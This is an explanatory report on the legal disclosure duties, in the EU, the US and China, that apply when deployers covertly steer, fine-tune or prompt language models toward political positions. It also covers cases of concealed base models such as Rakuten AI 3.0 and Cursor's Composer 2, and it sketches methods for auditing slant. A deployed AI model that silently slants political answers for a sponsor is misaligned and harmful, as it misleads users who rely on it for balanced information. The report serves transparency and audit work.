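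By that test the city council is probably the provider of Ask the City, since it built the application and public authorities count as providers. The foundation that made Heron-Civic published only a model. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but the European Commission excludes free, open-source components, including models, that are not AI systems in themselves. The foundation therefore has no obligations to residents under this article, even though it changed the model's political defaults.

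The council itself only has to reveal the "artificial, non-human nature" of what the resident is talking to. A banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough, and its wording would be the same for Heron, Heron-Civic or a steered copy of either. The Commission hopes the notice will help people decide how far to trust an answer. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general warning about AI bias hardly weakened a chatbot's influence, and a notice that doesn't mention bias is unlikely to do better.

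Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated text. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If an official reviewed Ask the City's summary of the port plan and the council took editorial responsibility for publishing it, the summary would need no label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

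### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, distinct from the rules for systems built on those models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities, limits and training data. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Of these documents, the public has a right to see only the summary.

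Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model has these duties only if they become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), that happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

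Suppose that Heron has 70 billion parameters and that its developer used $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train it. A third of that is $10^{24}$. The foundation now fine-tunes Heron on 50 million tokens, over 300 times the text in an average run by Graham and colleagues. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (50 \times 10^6) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19}$$

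Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The result is about 0.002% of the threshold. The foundation would have to train Heron on about 2.4 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

Steering needs far less compute. Recording activations takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running 2,560 texts of 100 tokens each through Heron takes about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations. This probably doesn't count as training compute, because steering involves no training.

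A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a lower threshold, which is a third of $10^{23}$ operations for a model without systemic risk.

| Change to Heron | Operations | Share of the main threshold ($10^{24}$) | Share of the lower threshold ($3.3 \times 10^{22}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | 0 | 0 |
| Finding a steering direction | $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.000004% | 0.0001% |
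| Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens | $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.002% | 0.06% |

Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification. If the modified model had a free and open-source licence and posed no systemic risk, the modifier would not need to provide technical documentation, only a copyright policy and a public summary of the added data. The summary could still help an investigator by showing where the new text came from.

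The Commission designed this compute threshold to identify changes in what a model can do, and it accepts that few modifications currently meet it. Lowering the threshold would be a poor way to address hidden political slant. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on fifty slanted examples would also cover almost every hobbyist, and no compute threshold could cover slant added through a system prompt. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but a model that has only become more favourable to one party is no more general or capable than before.

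### Manipulation and elections

The AI Act also bans some manipulation. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

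Concealed steering might well count as a deceptive technique. The legal scholar Théo Antunes, whose work appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, reserves the term persuasion for systems that try to convince "through logical reasoning". A chatbot that leaves out a court ruling is hardly doing that. The other conditions are harder to meet. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, partisan chatbots changed people's opinions and how they divided imaginary budgets, but that does not show that a real user made a different decision and suffered significant harm.

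Stricter duties will apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. A July 2026 amendment, summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed these duties for many systems. For these election-related systems, they start on 2 December 2027. Providers will have to register the system in an EU database and give deployers instructions that cover its purpose and limits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify as high-risk both chatbots that political actors use to persuade voters and chatbots that match voters with parties. The Harbour Party's assistant would therefore be high-risk.

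The classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies, including in its advertising, regardless of the actual effect. A provider can therefore hide its aim by calling its product a general assistant, and auditors can seldom prove intent.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside the class if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about elections. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) concludes that a chatbot without such a safeguard may count as a voting advice tool, but says the point is "somewhat buried" and calls for an explicit rule. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They would probably not cover the invented ministry chatbot that leaves out the killings of 1974, because the draft requires a link to an election or referendum.

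### Advertising, platforms and consumer law in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising (2024/900), which has applied since 10 October 2025, comes closer to requiring disclosure of a change to a model's political defaults. It covers messages that political actors publish or commission, and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative process. These messages are normally paid for or part of a campaign, but in-house work also counts. The publisher must label the advertisement and name the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the vote or law concerned.

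Suppose a shipping company pays the host of Ask the City to steer the model's answers in favour of the port closure while parliament debates the plan. Those answers could count as political advertising, and residents would then have a right to know who paid. But the regulation is written for separate advertisements that a publisher can label one by one. It is unclear how a host would apply it to a model whose answers all lean slightly the same way. If the host steers the answers out of its own convictions, and no political actor, payment or campaign is involved, the regulation probably doesn't apply.

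Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate. They must report the assessment to the European Commission and later publish a version of it. The Commission confirms that these duties extend to AI systems embedded in such platforms, which would include Grok on X. Platforms must also explain the main parameters they use to rank the posts users see. No equivalent rule requires a chatbot's provider to explain the main influences on the chatbot's political answers.

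Consumer law is broader, though it was not written with politics in mind. The European Commission says the AI notice does not replace the ban on misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. A company that sells a partisan model as an independent voter guide would be an obvious target for enforcement. Merely failing to disclose a model's political leaning is less clearly misleading, because a court would first have to decide that the leaning is a main characteristic of a chatbot and that knowing about it would change a typical consumer's choice.

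### What US agencies can ask of suppliers

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Under the second exception, a supplier could use a partisan or ideological instruction if it showed that instruction to users.

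In December 2025 the head of the White House budget office, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Every new request for a language model must ask the supplier for four things: its acceptable use policy, its model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about:

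- system prompts, content filters and steps in training that affect accuracy
- the results and methods of tests for political bias
- training or development outside the United States
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- controls added by a supplier that did not develop the model, such as system prompts, fine-tuning and filters

The last two items fit retuning better than anything in the AI Act. If an agency were offered a model built on Qwen, it could ask what Qwen's developer had changed to satisfy Chinese regulators, and a reseller would have to disclose its own fine-tuning if asked. Vought doesn't mention steering, but his list of added controls gives only examples, and steering would easily fit.

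An agency doesn't have to ask for bias tests, however, because the memo lists them among its optional requests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported instead that suppliers must measure and disclose political bias. A supplier's model card may already contain some test results. The supplier discloses all this to the agency, not to the public. According to Lawfare, agencies use language models to deliver benefits and communicate with citizens, so the people who read the models' answers may never see the documents.

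The memo also has large gaps, because it exempts national security systems and models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence. For those open-source models, agencies "should" carry out their own checks first. An official who downloads Heron-Civic therefore has no supplier to question, while one who buys access through a contractor does. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and a Department of Energy (2026) letter from May implements the memo at that department. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

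### Deception and foreign agents in US law

Outside government purchasing, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A company would risk violating Section 5 if it advertised a chatbot as "unbiased" while secretly steering it towards one party. The risk is much lower without such a claim, because the law contains no general duty to describe a product's politics.

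State attorneys general enforce similar laws, sometimes for political reasons. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers could be a deceptive business practice. The case for deception was weak because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, but the episode shows how an official can use consumer law to pressure companies over answers he dislikes.

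If a foreign government is behind the change, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 may apply. It covers people who engage in political activities or publicity within the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, political party or other foreign principal. They must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and describe the relationship. They must also state conspicuously on any materials they distribute for the principal that they are doing so on its behalf, and send the department copies within 48 hours.

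A US host that accepted a foreign ministry's instructions on how its chatbot should describe a border dispute could fall under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, though the law exempts some commercial activity. Congress wrote the Act for pamphlets and broadcasts. Filing a copy of every chatbot answer would be impractical, so it would be more sensible to apply the law to the instructions. A host that only offers a Chinese model that still repeats official positions would not be covered, because it does not act for the Chinese government. Since February 2025, Justice Department policy has limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which leaves mainly civil enforcement.

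### How far a law could compel disclosure

Congress or a state could try to close the gap by requiring companies to disclose political retuning. The First Amendment restricts such laws because it protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to California's requirement that pregnancy clinics provide notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

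In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled on an issue closer to political AI. California had required social networks to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

The wording of a disclosure law would therefore matter a great deal. Courts would probably strike down a duty to state "this model leans to the right", because it would make a company accept someone else's definition of the political centre. A law would have a much better chance of surviving if it required checkable facts, such as "we fine-tuned Heron in March on articles from these publishers". Those facts would also be more useful to auditors, who could test the effects of the fine-tuning themselves. A company could still argue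 that any notice singling out *political* changes is controversial.

Courts have not settled how far chatbot answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, early in a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do. The government has more freedom as a buyer, because it can decide what it wants to pay for. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that it may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. An agency could therefore demand a neutral model for its own staff, but it would have a weaker legal case for requiring the supplier to change the version it sells to everyone else.

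### State laws on frontier models and training data

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also focus on large frontier developers. The three laws address severe safety risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, but not political slant.

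Heron used $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is 3% of California's threshold. The foundation, the host and the council are not developers of a frontier model, and they are also too small for the main duties to apply. Even a company that meets every condition has to publish safety information but does not have to disclose its model's political defaults.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and explain how the data serve the system's purpose. The law has no size threshold, and it defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Fine-tuning counts as substantial modification if it materially changes how the system functions or performs.

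A foundation that offered a fine-tuned version of Heron to Californians might therefore have to disclose that it had used, say, 3,000 articles from a government news agency, but not how those articles changed the model's answers. The law doesn't cover system prompts, because they involve no training data. Steering is a borderline case, because it uses example texts but doesn't train the model on them. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it compels speech.

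Since 2019, California law has also prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. As with Article 50, clearly telling users that they are talking to a bot satisfies the law, regardless of what the bot then says about the candidates.

### China: naming the registered model

Chinese law, which also controls the content of political answers, requires more disclosure about which model a service uses. Applications that only call another company's registered model through an API must register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, through a simpler process than the one for the model. According to the regulator's notices, applications must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page.

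Users in China can therefore often find out which model an application uses, while neither the EU nor the United States generally requires this disclosure. If Ask the City disclosed its model, investigators would have the answer to their first question. But the number only shows that the service went through an official procedure, and users can't learn from it how the developer trained the model to answer questions about Tiananmen.

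Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Like the labels required by the European rules, these identify the content as artificial. During an inspection, providers must explain to officials the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Rules from 2022 require companies to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their recommendation algorithms, a category that includes generative algorithms. That disclosure might include a full account of a model's politics, but the regulator has little reason to demand one, since it sets many of the political requirements itself.

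### One steered model in two markets

Lantern, an invented company, runs the open-weight model Heron on its own servers and sells a chatbot under its own name in the EU and the United States. It steers the model to favour lower taxes because its owner believes in them. The model's weights match the published ones, and Lantern uses no hidden prompt. Lantern's disclosure duties depend mostly on other facts about the case.

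| Additional fact | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tell users that they face an AI and mark the text | No general federal duty to disclose |
| Lantern advertises the chatbot as neutral | Ban on misleading consumers | Ban on deceptive practices |
| A party pays for the steering during an election campaign | Advertising label naming the party; high-risk duties from December 2027 | A "paid for by" notice, if the answers count as paid campaign advertising |
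| A foreign government directs the steering | Advertising label, if the answers count as political advertising; a ban on most foreign sponsors in the last three months before a vote | Registration as a foreign agent and a notice on the material, if no exemption applies |
| Lantern sells the chatbot to a government agency | Whatever the contract requires | Basic documents; details of added controls if a federal agency asks |

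On these facts alone, Lantern can keep the steering secret in both the EU and the United States. It did no training, so it isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model. The EU requires it to show a banner about AI, and most US states don't require even that. Users who later learned about the steering could reasonably complain, but they would struggle to name a rule that Lantern had broken.

An unguarded sales claim affects Lantern's legal position more than anything technical. Once Lantern promises neutrality, regulators in both markets can compare that promise with the model's behaviour, and measurements of a political shift become legal evidence. A cautious company would therefore promise nothing, because under existing law silence about political defaults is safer than even a modest and mostly accurate claim of balance.

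### When the deployer is a government

The AI Act treats public authorities as providers and deployers, so a ministry that steers its own chatbot must still tell users that they are talking to an AI. Each member state decides how far it can fine its own public bodies. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* excludes a politically neutral chatbot from the high-risk class if it gives people voting times and places on behalf of an election authority.

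The advertising regulation exempts official information from public authorities only if it is not designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. A ministry whose chatbot promoted the port closure while parliament was debating it might lose this exemption and have to label the answers.

National constitutions can impose stricter limits. In 2022 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Angela Merkel, as chancellor, had violated the right of the far-right party AfD to equal opportunities. She had condemned the election of a state premier with AfD votes, and the government had published her remarks on official websites. A German ministry whose chatbot disparaged an opposition party would face the same objection. The rule protects competition between parties, so it would do little for the families of dead strikers if a ministry's chatbot omitted the deaths.

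In the United States, the First Amendment does not require the government's own speech to be neutral, and the FTC's ban on deception does not bind federal agencies. Vought expects agencies that build their own models to document the training, tests and controls internally, but he leaves them to consider whether the memo's requirements should apply. AB 2013 is unusual in counting state and local agencies as developers, so a California city that fine-tuned Heron for its residents might have to publish the same summary as a company.

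Federal spending law also limits secrecy. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda, and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, applies this ban to material that conceals an agency's role as its source. In 2015 the office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by getting supporters to share a social media message that did not identify the agency as its author. The same reasoning could apply if a department secretly paid Lantern to favour its policies. If the department put a slanted chatbot on its own website, this objection would largely disappear because the source would be obvious. Journalists could still request the system prompt or steering settings under the Freedom of Information Act, though the department might withhold them as a supplier's trade secret.

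Disclosure laws are harder to apply to a foreign government. The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers those who act for such a government within the United States, so a ministry that ran a chatbot from its own country and had nobody working for it in the US would probably not have to register. The AI Act applies to foreign bodies that offer a system in the EU, but a European regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign state.

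## Licences, model cards and voluntary disclosure

Lantern, the invented company that secretly steers Heron towards favouring lower taxes, must still follow Heron's licence, which sets out the developer's terms for using the model. Whoever publishes a derivative model usually also writes a model card, and some companies make further voluntary promises. These sources often help an investigator identify what a model was built from, but they seldom show how its political answers have changed.

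### What the licences require

DeepSeek's current licence is the standard MIT text. Its only condition, according to ConductAtlas' *Attribution and Notice Requirement*, is that any copy of the model, or of a substantial part of it, must include the original copyright and permission notice. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss and Alibaba for Qwen3, also requires anyone who distributes a changed file to mark it as changed.

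Other developers require more visible credit. Under Meta's licence for Llama 4, anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any model made from it must begin with "Llama". The Japanese company rinna credits the earlier Llama 3 in the name of its derivative, llama-3-youko-8b, and credits Meta in a single sentence in its *Notice*.

The Chinese company Moonshot added a paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, which *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) quotes in full. The paragraph requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on its interface. Moonshot changed the terms again for Kimi K3 in July 2026, so anyone modifying a model has to check the licence of each release.

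| Licence | Example | Credit to the original | Notice of changes | Description of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | In a notice kept with each copy | Not required | Not required |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss, Qwen3 | In notices kept with each copy | Changed files must be marked | Not required |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | On the interface of large commercial products | Not required | Not required |
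| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 | On the product or its website, and in the derivative's name | Not required | Not required |

The Apache licence requires a notice that a file was changed but not a description of the change, so the same notice could cover better grammar or a new position on a disputed border. The MIT and Apache conditions apply only to people who pass on copies. Lantern keeps its copy on its own servers and sells answers, so under either licence it could leave Heron's name out of its product.

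Display rules cover hosted services, but their limits can be unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether the Kimi clause would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean data for training another model, and how to count monthly users. Normally only the copyright holder can enforce a licence, and a developer that is pleased to see its model spread may have no reason to.

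A licence could go further and require anyone who modifies a model to describe political changes. DeepSeek's older licence, archived by ScanCode LicenseDB, had a similar clause requiring anyone who distributed the model or a derivative to pass on its use restrictions and notify later users. But "political change" would be hard to define, and a modifier who wanted to hide such changes could start from an MIT-licensed model instead.

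### Model cards and base-model tags

On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model writes its card and can name the base model in the metadata at the top. The site uses this entry, the base-model tag, to draw a "model tree" of the model's ancestors and derivatives. The tree for Perplexity's R1 1776 lists 11 models fine-tuned from it, so someone who gets an odd answer from one of them knows to test both R1 1776 and its base model, DeepSeek-R1.

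The tag is only as reliable as the uploader. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), far too many for its staff to inspect individually, so other users do much of the checking. In one exchange, reposted by the modifier katsukiai, a user pointed out that a model derived from DeepSeek's must credit DeepSeek, and asked why the modifier had written a new licence. Users can make such a complaint only if they already know where the model came from.

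Nvidia, which publishes open models itself, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. It will therefore run the site that displays its competitors' model trees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder.

Even a correct tag may point to a poorly documented original model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored DeepSeek 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, although the company had named general types of sources, such as web pages, e-books and licensed datasets.

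### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a government programme, paid part of the training cost. Rakuten explained the model's origin only by saying that it had drawn on "the best from the open source community" and its own bilingual data.

Within a day, developers found a more specific answer in the model's configuration file, which software reads to load it. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, the file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3", and the model's 61 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers matched DeepSeek-V3. The model card by Rakuten (2026) lists 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, the same as DeepSeek's model.

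A configuration file identifies a model's design, but someone else could have trained new weights with that design. Thinking Machines, an American company, openly used part of DeepSeek-V3's design in Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and so can't simply be a copy. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on such cases, treats India's Sarvam AI as another DeepSeek derivative because it used two techniques that DeepSeek had published, but this doesn't show that it reused DeepSeek's weights.

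The evidence against Rakuten is stronger because the size also matches and because Huxiu and KOCPC both report that Rakuten added a notice crediting DeepSeek after the criticism. Rakuten very likely started from DeepSeek's weights. Both models can be downloaded, so anyone with enough storage could confirm this by comparing them.

Huxiu also reports that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and released the model under Apache 2.0. How serious the breach was depends on which version of V3 Rakuten used. *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on an open-source forum, notes that DeepSeek first released V3's weights under its older licence and later released a version under MIT. If Rakuten used the later version, it only had to keep the MIT notice, so adding it afterwards largely fixed the problem. If it used the earlier one, it also had to pass on the older licence's restrictions on use.

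Rakuten apparently never added the correction to the model card, which still did not mention DeepSeek in July 2026. The model tree for a compressed copy, aixsatoshi's *RakutenAI-3.0-AWQ*, begins with Rakuten's model, which suggests that Rakuten had left the base-model tag empty. A volunteer's card for another compressed copy, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, does mention DeepSeek-V3's architecture.

Rakuten had named its base model before. According to a description of RakutenAI-7B hosted by NVIDIA, Rakuten built it from Mistral-7B. In April 2025 the company also filed a voluntary report on how it classifies AI risks, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). That report covers the company's general practices, so users can't learn from it what a model released eleven months later is made from.

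For anyone judging the politics of Rakuten's model, the missing name of the base model was a bigger problem than the missing licence file. A tester who knew that the model was built on DeepSeek-V3, which censors some answers about China, would think to ask it in Japanese about Taiwan or the disputed Senkaku Islands and compare its answers with DeepSeek-V3's. The card warns only that the model may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs", which is true of any language model.

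Public funding did not require secrecy either. GENIAC's website quotes another participant's plan to use several open-source models as bases. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), Sakana AI's launch-day announcement of another model that drew on GENIAC-funded research, names Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as the base. It explains which stages of training the company did itself and compares the result with two Nemotron models on 25 benchmarks. It also acknowledges that scores on questions answered from the model's own knowledge had not improved much. The benchmarks cover skills such as web research and reading long documents, but the same format would work for political questions.

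### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi

In the same week as Rakuten's release, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* attributed the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but did not name the model the company had continued to train.

Cursor built its new coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Huxiu reports that developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's API. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot's staff checked what the developers had found.

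Cursor employee Lee Robinson responded on 20 March in a post quoted by Dataconomy. He said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's training. By that figure, Cursor used about three times the base model's compute, far above the EU's one-third threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to correct it with the next model.

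Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor used Kimi through a host, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's annualised revenue was $2 billion in February, according to *Cursor Ships Composer 2*. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the level at which the Kimi K2 clause would require a product to display the name. Cursor may not have broken any licence, because a commercial agreement can replace a public one, but Moonshot did not say whether this agreement waived the display requirement.

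Cursor soon disclosed much more in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 and explains that the company chose it because it codes well and runs efficiently. In early April, the launch post linked to this report but still did not name Kimi. The successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's added training data as undisclosed. A modifier can therefore disclose the base model but withhold the texts that matter most for explaining a change.

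Programmers rarely ask a coding model about politics, so the political stakes were lower than in Rakuten's case. Both discoveries depended on labels that the companies had left in place. A host can easily rename a model in its API responses, and someone who modifies a model can disguise its configuration file with some extra programming. Outsiders would then need to compare the weights or run statistical tests on the model's answers.

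### A Saudi model with a named developer

More governments now have to decide what to disclose. The number of sovereign AI models trained locally from open weights more than doubled between late 2024 and June 2026, according to an index by the research institute CNAS cited in Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026).

A recent example comes from Humain, the Saudi company behind Humain Chat. According to Huxiu, its model M3 first appeared on 2 September 2026, described as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that it had the same name and size as M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, and Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, confirmed that it was based on that model. Humain (2026) named MiniMax as the developer in the headline of its press release the next day, and a summary published with the release said that Humain had commissioned the model and MiniMax had delivered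 it.

Unlike the Rakuten card, this tells readers who ordered the work and who did it. Humain also published a comparison with the base model. Wallstreetcn reports that the average score on seven Arabic tests rose by 9.03 percentage points to 89.37%. These tests measure ability in Arabic, so they can't show whether answers about the Saudi government changed.

### OpenAI's promises on localisation

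OpenAI has made more specific promises about political content. Its February 2026 policy lets localisation change a consumer product's tone but not its balance of facts. If a legal requirement makes ChatGPT omit something, OpenAI promises to state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also promises to identify any added information. For example, a resident who asked about the port of Orlen might read that the answer leaves out a court ruling because of a publication ban.

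These promises don't extend to a government that commissions its own version or a company that builds an application on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's general prohibitions, including those on manipulation and on eroding participation in civic life, apply everywhere, but OpenAI decides what counts as a violation. Its pilot for students in Estonia, which adds the local curriculum, is part of an education product, so it is unclear whether the consumer promises cover it.

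Outsiders can partly test the promises by asking the local and international versions of ChatGPT the same question 100 times each, with memory off. Suppose the court ruling appears in 90 international answers but only 15 local ones, and five of the other local answers include a notice. The remaining 80 local answers omit the ruling without explanation, so the balance of facts has changed and OpenAI has probably broken its promise.

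Smaller differences would be harder to interpret, because the two versions may search different news sites. The promise to mark omissions mentions only legal requirements. A tester can't tell whether a fact is missing because of a law, an informal request from a ministry or OpenAI's own caution.

OpenAI could make its promises easier to check by publishing the instructions it gives ChatGPT for each country and a log of the legal demands it receives. Outsiders would still have to trust that both were complete, since they can't inspect ChatGPT's weights.

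### A disclosure for an invented national model

The country that contains the port of Orlen now releases Tern 1, a national model built on Heron. Its disclosure could fit on half a page:

> **How Tern 1 differs from Heron**
>
> Tern 1 is a fine-tuned version of Heron 70B, released on 4 March. The model card gives the checksums of both files. The Ministry of Education commissioned and paid for Tern 1 and chose the texts about the northern border. The Civic Language Foundation fine-tuned Heron on 50 million tokens of schoolbooks, laws and newspapers, including 3,000 sample answers about the border. The ministry's website adds a system prompt, which the model card prints in full. It uses no steering or filters. Tern 1 puts the government's claim to the border region first and uses official place names. Other political answers may have changed unintentionally. A university asked both models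 100 questions on each of two topics, in five wordings. Answers favouring the government rose from 18% to 46% on the border and from 20% to 24% on the port of Orlen, though the Orlen rise could be chance. Mentions of the neighbouring country's border claim fell from 92% to 71%. All questions and answers are public. Users can choose the unmodified model, "Original Heron", from the menu, but it makes more grammatical mistakes in the national language.

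Each item has a different use, and some are much cheaper than others.

| Item | Use | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Lets others compare the models and test for inherited defaults | Almost nothing | Readers may reject the model because of where its base comes from |
| Who ordered the change | Identifies who is responsible | Little, if the contracts allow it | A sponsor may hide behind an intermediary |
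| Method | Shows whether a test of the file covers the service | A few hours, and an update after each change | A published prompt is easier to get around |
| Topics affected | Tells users when to consult another source | Broad testing, since fine-tuning can affect unrelated topics | An incomplete list gives false reassurance |
| Results before and after | Show the size and direction of the change | 2,000 answers to generate and score | The deployer can choose flattering questions |
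| Unmodified version | Lets users compare answers themselves | Hosting a second model | The original may break local law or write the language badly |

The name and exact version of the base model are the most useful details to disclose for the effort involved. If Rakuten had added one line with this information to its model card, any tester could have compared the model with its base without first searching the configuration file. A funder such as GENIAC could require this disclosure as a condition of its grants.

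Before-and-after results take more work to produce, but not a prohibitive amount. Checking the scores takes ten hours if people read a tenth of the 2,000 answers at three minutes each. The results are easier to trust if a university chooses the questions.

Outsiders can check the origin and the results by examining the models themselves. Without more access, they have to trust the ministry's account of who ordered the change and its claim that its website uses no steering.

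The list of topics could make people distrust accurate answers, as warnings about bias did in experiments. Stating the direction and size of the change should limit this distrust, since a user who knows that Tern 1 favours the government's position on the border has no particular reason to doubt its answers about chemistry.

Few residents will open a model card, so the website should also show a short notice beside answers about the border, with a link to the full disclosure and a button that sends the same question to Heron. If the law forbids the ministry from offering Heron's answer, the ministry can at least say so in the notice and name the original model. Other services built on Tern 1 would show the notice only if their developers chose to copy it, because an MIT or Apache licence would not require them to.
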